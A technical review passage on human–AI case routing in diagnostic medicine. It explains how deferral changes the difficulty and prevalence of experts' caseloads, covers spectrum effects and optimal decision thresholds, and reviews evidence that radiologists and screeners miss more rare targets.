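The comparison helps when the model is equally confident on cases that differ in difficulty for the expert, like the clear and the blurred photograph earlier. Suppose a model is 60% sure on each of 200 cases, and an expert with an overall accuracy of 90% would be right on 85% of 120 of them and on 50% of the other 80. A confidence-based router defers all 200, and the expert gets 102 + 40 = 142 right. A router that compares the model's and the expert's chances of being right defers only the 120. The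 expert gets 102 of those right and the model gets 48 of the remaining 80, for a total of 150. The selection effect is −19 points with the confidence-based router and −5 with the comparison, because the comparison doesn't send the expert the 80 cases they would do worst on.

It is uncertain how much of this gain is available in practice. For the photographs, always picking the right answer when either the model or the crowdworker gave it would have reached 95.8% accuracy, nearly 6 points above the confidence-based router, but no real router can do that without knowing the answers. The retinal photographs suggest a smaller gain. Predicting doctors' disagreement directly was better than relying on a classifier's spread by only 1.5 to 4.7 points on a scale where guessing scores 50, and disagreement is not quite the same as error.

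Disputed cases complicate the comparison between models and experts. When the answer key is a panel's majority view, a single doctor scores badly on the cases that split the panel, and a router trained on those scores learns to leave those cases with the model. But Raghu and colleagues identified such patients as those who most need another doctor's opinion.

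## Spectrum effects: why diagnostic accuracy depends on the mix of patients

Medicine encountered the selection effect long before AI systems routed cases to humans. A diagnostic test's accuracy is measured on one set of patients, and the test is then used on another. Its sensitivity and specificity can be expected to stay the same only if the diseased people in the clinic are as easy to detect as those in the study, and the healthy people as easy to clear. Doctors often assumed that the difference in patients didn't matter, because sensitivity counts only people who have the disease and specificity only people who don't, so changing the proportions of the two groups cannot by itself change either figure.

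Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978) argued in *Problems of Spectrum and Bias in Evaluating the Efficacy of Diagnostic Tests* that a study overstates a test's accuracy unless it includes a broad range of both diseased and healthy patients. A study can also overstate accuracy if the people who interpret the test result and the people who decide the true diagnosis do not work independently. They thought that avoiding these faults might have prevented the early optimism, and later disillusionment, over two blood tests, the carcinoembryonic antigen test for cancer and the nitro-blue tetrazolium test for bacterial infection.

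Case-control studies, a common design, are prone to spectrum effects. Researchers recruit people known to have a disease separately from people known not to have it, and they tend to pick people whose condition is more clear-cut than it would be in practice, as the textbook chapter *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* explains. In *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) give an invented example of a family doctor choosing a test for bacterial infection. One report compared 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 people from an orthopaedic clinic, and found a sensitivity and specificity of 97% each. Another report tried the same test on the general population and found 72% and 92%. If 10% of the doctor's own patients are infected, a patient who tests positive has a 78%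 chance of infection by the first report's figures and a 50% chance by the second's.

In *Spectrum bias in the evaluation of diagnostic tests* (1992), Lachs and colleagues measured the effect in 366 adults at an emergency department and walk-in clinic whose doctors had ordered a urine test for a suspected infection. Before the test, each doctor recorded the patient's symptoms and estimated the chance of infection. Laboratory technicians who did not see these notes then tested the urine with a dipstick that changes colour in the presence of white blood cells or certain bacterial products, and checked the result against a culture. The dipstick caught 92% of infections among the 107 patients whose doctors had put the chance above 50%, and 56% among the other 259.

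The same technicians tested both groups with the same dipstick, without knowing which group a patient belonged to. The 36-point difference is therefore a selection effect, not a response effect. Patients whom doctors strongly suspected of having an infection had many typical symptoms, and the strip probably detected their infections more easily.

A test's accuracy can also vary with patient characteristics other than disease severity. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a study of an exercise test for coronary artery disease in which a positive result multiplied the odds of disease by 17.0 in people with systolic blood pressure between 100 and 140, but by only 3.8 in people with higher pressure.

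Researchers first called this problem spectrum bias, but Mulherin and Miller (2002) proposed "spectrum effect" because "bias" suggests a mistake in the study. The figures of 92% and 56% can both be correct, each for its own kind of patient. The mistake comes when someone averages the two, or measures only one, and applies the result to a different mix of patients. They recommended reporting sensitivity and specificity separately for each kind of patient, which is simple, but dividing patients this way soon leaves too few in each group.

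### Disease as a cut on a continuous scale

Many diseases have no sharp boundary. Brenner and Gefeller (1997) showed what follows for accuracy with a model that Usher-Smith and colleagues later adapted. Each patient has a true value $x$ of some trait, such as fasting blood glucose, and has the disease if $x$ is at or above a cut $c$. The test measures $x$ with some error and comes out positive if the measurement is at or above $c$. If the errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the test misclassifies a patient with probability

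$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{|x-c|}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. This probability is one half at the cut and shrinks quickly on either side. Sensitivity is the average chance of a correct result over everyone who has the disease:

$$\text{sensitivity}=\frac{\int_c^{\infty}\Phi\!\left(\frac{x-c}{\sigma}\right)f(x)\,dx}{\int_c^{\infty}f(x)\,dx}.$$

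The function $f(x)$ describes how patients are distributed along the scale. Specificity is the corresponding average over patients below the cut. The quality of the test enters only through $\sigma$, so the same test has a different sensitivity when the shape of $f$ above the cut is different.

This example uses the diabetes cutoff of 7.0 millimoles of glucose per litre and assumes a measurement error of 0.5. To keep the arithmetic short, it also assumes that every patient has one of four true values. The table compares 1,000 people at a screening session with 1,000 patients whom family doctors referred to a specialist clinic.

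| True glucose | Chance that the test is wrong | People at screening | Patients at the clinic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.5 (clearly healthy) | 0.1% | 800 | 300 |
| 6.75 (borderline healthy) | 31% | 100 | 200 |
| 7.25 (borderline diabetic) | 31% | 60 | 150 |
| 8.5 (clearly diabetic) | 0.1% | 40 | 350 |
| **Prevalence** | | 10% | 50% |
| **Sensitivity** | | 81% | 91% |
| **Specificity** | | 96% | 88% |

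At screening, 60 of the 100 diabetics are borderline, and the test misses about 18 or 19 of them. At the clinic, 150 of the 500 diabetics (30%) are borderline, so sensitivity is ten percentage points higher. Specificity is lower at the clinic because borderline patients make up 40% of the healthy patients there, compared with 11% at screening.

Prevalence and accuracy move together in this example, but prevalence alone does not determine accuracy. In one of Usher-Smith and colleagues' simulations, the trait followed a single bell curve, and moving the curve along the scale changed sensitivity and specificity by about 30 percentage points. In another, the trait followed a curve with two well-separated humps, so few patients were near the cutoff. At a prevalence of 20%, sensitivity was 85% and specificity was 95% with the single bell curve, compared with 98% and 99% with the two humps.

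### What thousands of accuracy studies show

If populations with more disease usually have values shifted upwards, sensitivity should be higher and specificity lower where disease is common. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review that tested this using 23 meta-analyses, which covered 416 studies and each pooled at least ten studies of one test. Prevalence had a statistically significant association with accuracy in eight of the 23. Specificity fell on average by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each extra point of prevalence, and sensitivity had no consistent trend. Between the lowest and highest prevalence within a single meta-analysis, sensitivity or specificity changed by 0 to 40 points. In one extreme case, CT scanning for blood clots in the lung, estimated sensitivity rose from 69% to 98% and specificity fell from 97% to 58% as prevalence rose from 25% to 82%.

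A much larger comparison, of 6,909 studies in 552 meta-analyses published by the Cochrane network, found that sensitivity was higher and specificity lower where disease was more common, as predicted. In the quarter of studies with the highest prevalence, the odds of detecting a true case were 1.47 times those in the lowest quarter, and the odds of clearing a healthy person were 0.47 times. At those ratios, a test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity where disease is rare would have about 85% sensitivity and 81% specificity where it is common. The behaviour of human readers is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the pattern held across types of test, including blood tests, which are not influenced by a reader's expectations about how many patients are ill.

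These comparisons cannot show why accuracy varies. Leeflang, Bossuyt and Irwig, in *Sensitivity and specificity do vary with disease prevalence*, list several mechanisms that would all produce similar patterns in the data. A population with more disease often has more severe disease. Referral removes patients whom an earlier test has already sorted. Readers who expect more disease may judge differently, for instance by lowering their thresholds. Some studies leave out patients who are hard to classify, some verify the diagnosis in only part of their sample, and some rely on a reference test that is often wrong.

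To distinguish some of these explanations, the review of 23 meta-analyses took those in which prevalence mattered and tested whether any recorded feature of the studies, such as the referral pattern or the method of checking, explained the variation better. Prevalence explained it better than any such feature in six of the seven meta-analyses that could be analysed. But studies describe their patients and methods so poorly that a weak result for referral, for example, is little evidence that referral doesn't matter. Prevalence is probably a proxy for causes that the studies didn't record.

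Incomplete checking of test results, known as partial verification, can produce figures that look much like a real change. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have cancer, and a test has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. It flags 80 patients with cancer and 90 without. Doctors do a biopsy on all 170, but on only one in ten of the 830 patients with a negative result. Those 83 biopsies find 2 of the 20 missed cancers and confirm that 81 patients do not have cancer. A study of the patients who had biopsies would report a sensitivity of 80/82, or 98%, a specificity of 81/171, or 47%, and a prevalence of 32% instead of 10%. As in the glucose example, prevalence and sensitivity go up and specificity goes down, but here neither the patients nor the test has changed.

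Researchers can correct this bias if they know how they chose patients for biopsy. Counting each checked negative ten times restores the 20 missed cancers and 810 healthy patients, which gives the true sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 90%. This works only if the test result alone decided who had a biopsy. If doctors also picked out patients who looked ill, the weights are wrong. Kohn, Carpenter and Newman, writing for emergency physicians, treat partial verification and spectrum bias as separate problems and work out whether each raises or lowers sensitivity and specificity. They also treat differential verification, in which patients with positive and negative results get different reference tests, as a separate category.

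### From referral to a router

A router filters patients as a referral does, so the spectrum effect applies to it. The expert's sensitivity on deferred cases equals their usual sensitivity only if, among diseased patients, being deferred is unrelated to the chance that the expert spots the disease. Likewise, their specificity is unchanged only if, among healthy patients, being deferred is unrelated to the chance that the expert correctly rules the disease out. This independence failed in Lachs and colleagues' study because the doctors' suspicion and the dipstick's reaction both depended on how pronounced the infection was. The doctors had formed their suspicion without looking at the dipstick. Independence is even more likely to fail with a router, which usually scores the same image that the expert will read.

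Sensitivity tends to rise with prevalence, but it can fall when a router selects the patients. Family doctors refer patients who seem ill, which shifts the whole population towards disease, whereas a router that defers on low confidence takes patients from both sides of the cutoff. If a router deferred 90% of the borderline patients and 5% of the clear ones among the 1,000 people from the screening session, it would hand over 186 people, 144 of them borderline. Prevalence in this group would be 30%, three times that at screening. An expert who makes errors at the same rates as the glucose test would have a sensitivity of 70% on them, down from 81%, and a specificity of 79%, down from 96%. A designer who knew only the usual tendency would wrongly expect the expert to catch a larger share of the disease.

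That calculation assumes that the patients near the model's cutoff are also near the expert's. If different patients are hard for the model and the expert, both figures will fall much less.

In one respect, a router's selection of cases is easier to study than referral by family doctors, because a designer can rerun the router on old cases. The designer can then follow Mulherin and Miller's advice, using the model's score to define the groups. To estimate the selection effect, they would measure the expert's sensitivity and specificity in each score band, then average each measure across the bands, weighting sensitivity by the band's share of deferred positives and specificity by its share of deferred negatives.

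The analogy between an expert and a dipstick fails mainly because an expert's sensitivity depends on the response effect as well as the spectrum effect. A dipstick reacts to a sample in the same way whatever the laboratory tested earlier that day, so only the spectrum effect can change its sensitivity between groups of patients.

Partial verification also recurs once the router is running. Patients whose scans the expert flags go on to a biopsy, but most of those the expert clears do not. Records of the deferred cases will therefore overstate the expert's sensitivity, and will do so where the expert misses most. Begg and McNeil (1988) listed the omission of uninterpretable results among the biases in studies of radiologic tests. A confidence-based router would probably defer many uninterpretable images, so an expert's record that leaves them out does not represent the cases the router defers.

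### Experts' accuracy by difficulty of case

Most published test sets lean towards either easy or hard cases. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection*, a review, warns that datasets built by vendors may contain too much obvious disease, which inflates the reported accuracy of AI. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) used 50 deliberately hard radiology cases, which the paper says introduces spectrum bias. Neither kind of test set shows how accurate an expert will be on the mix of cases a router sends them. Estimating that requires studies that report accuracy separately for easy and hard cases, as several recent ones do. The reliability of their results depends mostly on how the hard cases were identified.

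The study that selected cases most like a router does is *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, by Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026). They trained five kinds of neural network to diagnose skin lesions from magnified photographs and picked out images that all of them got wrong. Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years of experience, then diagnosed 190 of these images and 80 that every network had got right. The dermatologists' agreement with the recorded diagnosis, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.61 on the images the networks got right and 0.08, barely better than chance, on the images the networks got wrong. The dermatologists also agreed less with one another on these images, with a multi-rater kappa of 0.28 compared with 0.46.

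This is strong evidence that highly trained experts can fail where models fail, but the size of the drop doesn't predict how accurate experts would be on the cases a router defers. The two sets of images come from opposite ends of the range of difficulty, much like the patients in a case-control study, and a confidence-based router would defer a less extreme selection. Some of the recorded diagnoses for the images that every network got wrong may also be incorrect. Cino and colleagues name poor image quality as a primary cause of the failures, but the dermatologists had trouble with 18 blurred or low-quality images, which would be less than a tenth of the 190 even if all of them were in that set.

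*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports the accuracy of eight pathologists on 658 cases, split into three groups by difficulty. Without AI, they were right on 60.4% of the hard cases, 90.0% of the intermediate ones and 99.2% of the easy ones. The study had no independent ratings of difficulty, so it defined the hard cases as those the same eight pathologists had most often got wrong. Sorting this way would produce a gradient even if all the cases were equally hard. If each pathologist had an independent 83.2% chance of being right on every case, luck alone would have produced groups averaging about 68%, 85% and 96%. The model's accuracy is better evidence that the groups differ, because it played no part in the sorting. It was 94.1% on the hard cases, 99.1% on the intermediate ones and 100% on the easy ones.

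A cleaner method is to use one panel's agreement to define how hard each case is, then test different experts on the same cases. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, did this with 500 chest X-rays. Five radiologists had marked each X-ray for nine kinds of finding, and their majority view was treated as the correct answer. Three other radiologists matched it about 95% of the time when at least four of the five had agreed, and about 63% of the time when the panel had split three to two.

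Elangovan and colleagues explain these figures with a model. If a share $p$ of similar experts would give the majority answer on a case, another expert from the same group will give it with probability $p$. An expert's expected accuracy on a set of cases is then the average of $p$ over the set, so it depends directly on the mix of cases. With the measured figures, expected accuracy is about 89% on a caseload of 80% near-unanimous cases and 20% split ones. If a router deferred equal numbers of each, accuracy would be 79%, even with the same radiologists reading in the same way.

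The mix of cases also affects whether experts or AI appear more accurate. Elangovan and colleagues used the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive calls that are correct, to measure detection of tubes, pacemakers and other devices. The radiologists scored 0.98 where the panel agreed and 0.72 where it split, while the four AI models averaged 0.76 on the split cases. Part of the radiologists' drop comes from marking each reader against a majority view, which also affected Farzaneh and colleagues' physicians. *Prompt-dependent performance of multimodal AI model in oral diagnosis* found a similar pattern in oral diseases. Human experts' first diagnosis was right on 89% of the easy cases, 75% of the medium ones and 25% of the hard ones. With the best of three prompts, the AI's was right on 68%, 67% and 33%. The experts' advantage was statistically significant only on the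 easy cases.

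## How routing changes the share of positive cases

A router changes the prevalence of the expert's caseload as well as its difficulty. Suppose it defers a share $d_1$ of the positive cases and a share $d_0$ of the negative ones. If the prevalence among all cases is $\pi$, the odds that a case on the expert's list is positive are

$$\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{d_1}{d_0}.$$

Positives become more common on the list if the router defers them at a higher rate than negatives, and rarer if it defers them at a lower rate. The design of the router determines which of these happens.

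### Clearing the likely negatives

In breast screening, researchers call a model that clears low-risk women without a radiologist a rule-out device. Suppose that 60 of 10,000 screened women have cancer, a prevalence of 0.6%, and the model clears 7,000 women, 3 of whom have cancer. Of the 3,000 women left for radiologists to assess, 57 have cancer, so the prevalence in this group is 1.9%. The model sends radiologists 95% of the women with cancer and 29.6% of the women without it. The first share is 3.2 times the second, so the odds against cancer fall by a factor of 3.2, from about 166 to 1 (9,940/60) to about 52 to 1 (2,943/57).

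A router that defers 30% of cases to humans can multiply the prevalence of positives among those cases by at most 1/0.3, or 3.33, even if it defers every positive.

The share of positive cases rises similarly in real screening data. In *Use of Expected Utility (EU) to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rule-Out Devices*, Fan, Thompson and colleagues (2023) reanalysed a Norwegian simulation based on 122,969 mammograms that radiologists had already read. The simulation removed the 30%, 50% or 70% that an AI system would have cleared. The last two columns of the table follow from the published detection rates.

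| Share cleared by the AI | Cancers detected, as a share of all women | Cancers detected, as a share of the radiologists' list | Odds against |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.61% | 0.61% | 163 |
| 30% | 0.60% | 0.86% | 116 |
| 50% | 0.58% | 1.16% | 85 |
| 70% | 0.53% | 1.77% | 56 |

At 70%, the AI cleared about 13% of the cancers the radiologists found, compared with 5% in the invented example. The figures leave out cancers the radiologists missed, so true prevalence is somewhat higher in every row.

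### Deciding both confident ends

A router can also take the likely positives away from the expert. In the example, if the model's scores follow the two bell curves of signal detection theory, the shares it deferred imply a d′ of about 2.2. Suppose the model also sends women with very high scores straight to further tests, using a cut-off that 5% of healthy women exceed. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same 5% in one of its models of mammography.

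The model now recalls 539 women itself, 42 of whom have cancer. The radiologists read the other 2,461, 15 of whom have cancer. Prevalence on their list is back to the original 0.6% because the router has deferred about a quarter of the women with cancer and about a quarter of the healthy women. The list has none of the clear cases at either end of the score range. If the model recalled the high scorers and cleared nobody, the list would contain 18 women with cancer among 9,461, or 0.19%.

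When a router defers cases near 50% confidence, the share of positives among them equals their average predicted probability, provided the model's probabilities are accurate, so that 40% of the cases it scores at 40% are positive. An expert who received only the chest X-rays in Farzaneh and colleagues' uncertain band would then find disease in 36% to 64% of them, however rare it was in the hospital. In cancer screening, a miss is much worse than a false alarm, so sensible cut-offs are at far lower probabilities.

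### Routers trained on unbalanced classes

Prevalence can shift even if nobody designed the router to concentrate positives. Besides their galaxy study, Pesenti and colleagues tested three routers on four datasets: galaxy images, posts that might contain hate speech, small everyday photographs and chest X-rays. One router used selective prediction, another compared the model's confidence with an estimate of the expert's, and the third was part of a jointly trained system. With all three, the class balance of the training data influenced which classes the expert received. In the chest X-rays, the minority class made up 3.21% of the training data, and the routers deferred it disproportionately often. The models weren't especially poor, as they were right on about 82% of the galaxies, 87% to 88% of the posts and 92% of the photographs when they decided every case themselves.

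The share of a class that a router defers differs from that class's share of the expert's list. Suppose a router defers 20% of all X-rays, including half of the positives for a class with a prevalence of 3.21%. Those positives are 1.6% of all X-rays, so they make up 8% of the expert's list, and the expert's best threshold depends on this 8%. Saying that this router "defers 50% of the positives" could suggest a balanced list, but 92% of the list is negative.

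Even a perfectly calibrated model would defer a rare class disproportionately. At a prevalence of 3.21%, the odds against a positive are about 30 to 1. A case reaches a 90% probability of being positive only if the evidence is about 271 times as likely from a positive case as from a negative one. It reaches a 90% probability of being negative if the evidence is no more than 3.4 times as likely from a positive case. With a d′ of 2.2 again, a router that deferred every case with a 10% to 90% probability of being positive would defer about 63% of the positives and 5% of the negatives, so positives would make up about 30% of the deferred cases.

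Selective prediction behaves this way across many datasets. In *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*, Pugnana, Perini and colleagues (2024) compared 18 methods and examined seven two-class datasets in which the rarer class made up at most a quarter of cases. When the model kept 70% of cases, the rare class's share of those cases averaged less than half its overall share for 11 of the 18 methods. For those 11 methods, the rare class must therefore have been, on average, more than (1 − 0.7 × 0.5)/0.3, or about 2.2, times as common among the deferred cases as in the full set.

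Two methods avoided this. They are designed so that abstaining does not worsen the model's ranking of positives above negatives, and the rare class's share of the kept cases stayed close to its overall share. A designer who wants the share of positives among the expert's cases to stay close to the overall share can therefore choose one of these methods, though Pugnana and colleagues found that simpler confidence-based methods had the lowest error rates on the kept cases.

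Routing can raise or lower the share of positive cases that experts see. *Training Private Models That Know What They Don't Know* (2023) made one class artificially rare in two standard image datasets. Ordinary models deferred the rare class first, as expected. Models trained under strict privacy protection, which limits how much they can learn from any one example, became wrongly confident about the rare class. When the class was very rare, they often kept the images they had misclassified and deferred others. An expert who received cases from such a model would see too few of the rare ones, and the model would misclassify many of the rare cases it kept.

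### The best threshold for a new prevalence

Signal detection theory specifies how an expert should respond to a change in prevalence. Let $e$ be the evidence that the expert sees in a case, such as the appearance of a mammogram. Its likelihood ratio, $\Lambda(e)$, is how many times more likely that evidence is if the woman has cancer than if she is healthy. By Bayes' rule, the odds of cancer after seeing the evidence are the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio:

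$$\frac{P(\text{cancer}\mid e)}{P(\text{healthy}\mid e)}=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\,\Lambda(e).$$

Let a miss cost $C_M$ and a false alarm $C_F$. Recalling the woman has an expected cost of $C_F\,P(\text{healthy}\mid e)$, and clearing her has an expected cost of $C_M\,P(\text{cancer}\mid e)$. Recall is the cheaper choice when

$$\Lambda(e)>\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\times\frac{C_F}{C_M}.$$

The expert should therefore call a case positive when its likelihood ratio exceeds the odds against disease times the harm of a false alarm relative to that of a miss. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020) derives the best threshold from the same quantities. If correct answers also have value, $C_M$ is the difference in value between detecting a cancer and missing it, and $C_F$ is the difference between clearing a healthy woman and recalling her.

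For US breast screening, Fan and colleagues use an earlier estimate that a miss is 162 times as bad as a false alarm. The best threshold in the example is then a likelihood ratio of 166/162, or 1.02, before routing and 52/162, or 0.32, after. For double reading in Europe, they estimate that a miss is 111 times as bad, which gives thresholds of 1.49 and 0.47. Routing lowers the threshold by a factor of 3.2 in both cases.

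The figure of 162 comes from assuming that experienced radiologists already use the best threshold and working backwards from their behavior. It therefore reflects how radiologists trade off the two errors, and is weak evidence about whether that trade-off is right.

An expert with a d′ of 2.2 would lower the threshold by about half a standard deviation. If the expert's readings for the deferred women followed the same two bell curves as before, the expert would catch 54 of the 57 cancers instead of 49 and raise about 841 false alarms instead of 399. That is roughly 89 more false alarms for each extra cancer caught, so the change is worth making if up to 162 are acceptable.

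Fan and colleagues expect radiologists to adjust in this direction, and to adjust more as the device clears more women. The formula cannot show how people actually change their thresholds when prevalence changes, so that has to be measured.

### Evidence the router has already used

The calculation above assumes that deferral gives the expert information that the mammogram doesn't. But the model often defers a woman's case because of a feature the radiologist will also see, such as a dense mass. A radiologist who raises the estimated chance of cancer because the case was deferred, and again because of the mass, counts the mass twice.

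To avoid this, the expert needs the odds of cancer given both the evidence and the deferral:

$$\frac{P(\text{cancer}\mid e,\,r=1)}{P(\text{healthy}\mid e,\,r=1)}=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\;\Lambda(e)\;\frac{P(r=1\mid\text{cancer},e)}{P(r=1\mid\text{healthy},e)}.$$

The last fraction is how much more often the router defers women with cancer than healthy women whose mammograms look the same to the expert. If the model's score is unrelated to what the expert sees, both among women with cancer and among healthy women, the fraction is 0.95/0.296, or 3.2, and the expert should lower the threshold on the old scale by the full amount.

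If the model's score depended only on evidence that the expert also sees and weighs fully, two women with the same evidence would get the same score, and the router would defer both or neither, whatever their health. The fraction would then be 1, so the best threshold would stay the same even though prevalence on the list has tripled.

Lowering the threshold anyway would do harm. In the extreme case, the expert, again with a d′ of 2.2, sees exactly the evidence that the model scored. At the old threshold, the expert recalls about 52 of the 57 women with cancer and 1,350 healthy women. At the lower one, the expert recalls 57 and 2,840, which is nearly everyone on the list. The change adds about 290 false alarms for each extra cancer found, well above the 162 that would justify it.

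Real pairs of models and radiologists fall between these extremes. Mastrianni and colleagues, most of them scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration, measured the correlation between AI scores and radiologists' assessments of mammograms from the United States, Sweden and the Netherlands, separately for healthy and diseased cases. The last column of the table applies these correlations to the example, assuming bell curves throughout and an expert with the same d′ as the model.

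| Source of the mammograms | Correlation, healthy | Correlation, cancer | Best drop in the expert's threshold, in standard deviations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No correlation (assumed) | 0 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Emory University, US | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Karolinska, Sweden | 0.07 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| Radboud, Netherlands | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Expert sees all the model's evidence | – | – | 0 |

On these figures, the expert should still lower the threshold, by about three-quarters or more of the amount that prevalence alone suggests. The right reduction is probably smaller than that, because the Swedish radiologists recorded only "recall" or "no recall" and the American ones used a coarse scale, and both tend to weaken a measured correlation. The Dutch radiologist scored each woman from 0 to 100, and that set gives the smallest reduction, but it covered only 150 women and the correlations come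 from one radiologist out of twelve.

The overlap also changes radiologists' measured accuracy on the routed cases. In the American data, radiologists found 76% of all the cancers. At one cut-off, the AI would have routed 72.3% of the cancers and 30% of the healthy images to them. Their original readings had caught 86% of the routed cancers (62.2% of all the cancers) but only about half of those the AI would have cleared. Their false alarm rate was about the same on the routed images (22%) as overall (23%). The radiologists had made these readings without the AI's routing, so the ten-point rise in sensitivity is a selection effect, though the test set had only 119 images with cancer. Mastrianni and colleagues found that models that assumed no correlation fit the data from all three sources less well than models that included it.

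An expert can't work out the size of the overlap from the list alone. A designer can estimate it by rerunning the router on old cases and counting, at each level of the expert's recorded suspicion, how many of the women the router would have deferred had cancer. Those counts give the left-hand side of the formula directly.

The best cut-off for the router also depends on the expert. *Systems with Human Monitors* (Sorkin and Woods, 1985) treats an automatic alarm and the person it alerts as two noisy channels with partly correlated errors. It shows that the best alarm setting for the machine alone is not the best for the two together. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) models the same arrangement, with the person using a lower threshold when the machine signals and a higher one when it doesn't. An expert behind a rule-out router sees only the cases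 the machine has signalled, so only the lower threshold applies.

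## How experts' decision thresholds move when the share of positives changes

When the share of positives in an expert's list rises, the expert should call a case positive on less evidence, and signal detection theory specifies how much less. For two decades, psychologists have measured what people actually do, mostly by comparing a set in which half the cases are positive with one in which very few are. A router that clears likely negatives makes the opposite change, from a list with few positives to one with more.

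Studies usually find that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, or the low-prevalence effect.

### Misses when targets are rare

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, used an artificial baggage-screening task to show that people miss more targets when targets are rare. Laboratory searches normally contain a target at least half the time, whereas only about 0.3% of routine mammograms show cancer. Earlier experiments had also found that people overlook rare signals, but *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that those signals were fleeting. People still miss more of the rare targets when, as in real screening, the image stays visible until they move on.

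Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, suspected that people miss rare targets out of haste. Someone who answers "absent" on almost every trial gets faster at it, and may press the wrong key after seeing the target. When people could correct their last answer, they caught many of their own mistakes. But haste does not explain the misses in harder searches. People searching simulated X-rays of luggage kept missing rare targets even when experimenters slowed them down and let them correct their answers.

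The luggage images were hard enough to produce false alarms as well as misses, so d′ could be calculated. As targets became rarer, misses rose and false alarms fell while d′ did not change significantly, which means people had raised their thresholds. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, varied prevalence gradually and found that thresholds changed with it. The time people took to answer "absent" also changed with prevalence, but the time they took to find a target did not. They concluded that prevalence separately affects how much evidence a person needs to call an item a target and how long the person searches before giving up. A radiologist could therefore miss a rare cancer by dismissing a suspicious patch or by ending the search before reaching it.

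Observers' decision thresholds are consistently and substantially higher when positives are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each comparing a prevalence of 1% to 30% with one of 40% to 60%. The threshold was 1.80 standard deviations higher at low prevalence (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). These are standard deviations of the differences between observers, not of the evidence scale on which d′ is measured. The difference in d′ was only 0.13 (−0.11 to 0.37), which is consistent with no change.

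Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, which can be a sign that weak results went unpublished. Caruso and colleagues also could get usable data for fewer than half of about 140 eligible comparisons. They argue that missing studies are unlikely to overturn so large an effect, which seems right, but the true effect may be smaller than their estimate.

Training does not remove the effect. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues found that newly trained airport screeners also missed rare targets (*Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, 2013). In the meta-analysis, professionals' thresholds did not shift reliably more or less than novices'.

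People also respond to how rare each kind of target is. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a study of a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those from the 30 kinds that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Mitroff, one of the researchers, notes that any particular sign of breast cancer can be a tenth as common as breast cancer itself. So if the model confidently clears an unusual type of tumour, the router can triple the overall prevalence of cancer on a radiologist's list while leaving that type as rare as before.

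### The same cancers in the clinic and in a test session

In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe tested whether the prevalence effect occurs in radiologists' daily work. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's screening workload, slowly enough that prevalence rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Each mammogram went to one of 14 radiologists, none of whom reported recognising a test case. Nine months later, six of the 14 read all 100 in one session of about three hours, at 50% prevalence.

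The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the session. Their false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the session, a difference that was not statistically significant. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six radiologists in the session, and each of the other eight was found by at least one.

Because the cases were identical, the 18-point difference contains no selection effect. It does include any effect of the laboratory setting, where no patient's treatment depended on the answer. Evans and colleagues argue that radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, which would have reduced misses there. But a false alarm in the clinic means a healthy woman is called back and the department loses time, so radiologists may have been more willing to say "cancer" in the laboratory for reasons unrelated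 to prevalence.

We can measure these thresholds in standard deviations from the midpoint between the healthy and diseased bell curves. A threshold's position is the z-score of specificity minus the z-score of sensitivity, divided by two. Zero favours neither answer, and a positive number means the reader leans towards "healthy". The radiologists' threshold fell by 0.44, from 0.16 in the clinic to −0.28 in the session. Their d′ was 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the session, but 50 cancers are too few to show that the difference is real.

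The radiologists' drop of 0.44 is less than a sixth of what the best-threshold formula gives. Going from 1% to 50% prevalence cuts the odds against cancer by a factor of 99. A reader with a d′ of 1.6 and unchanged views about how bad each kind of error is should therefore lower the threshold by ln(99)/1.6, or 2.9 standard deviations, and recall almost everyone.

If thresholds move in proportion to the log odds, the rule-out router that raised prevalence from 0.6% to 1.9% would lower the radiologist's threshold by about 0.11 standard deviations. The formula suggests a drop of half a standard deviation when the model's evidence is independent of the radiologist's. With the smaller drop, the radiologist would catch about one more of the 57 cancers on the list, rather than five more. This is a rough extrapolation from one hospital, and few of the studies that Caruso and colleagues collected tested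 a prevalence below 1%.

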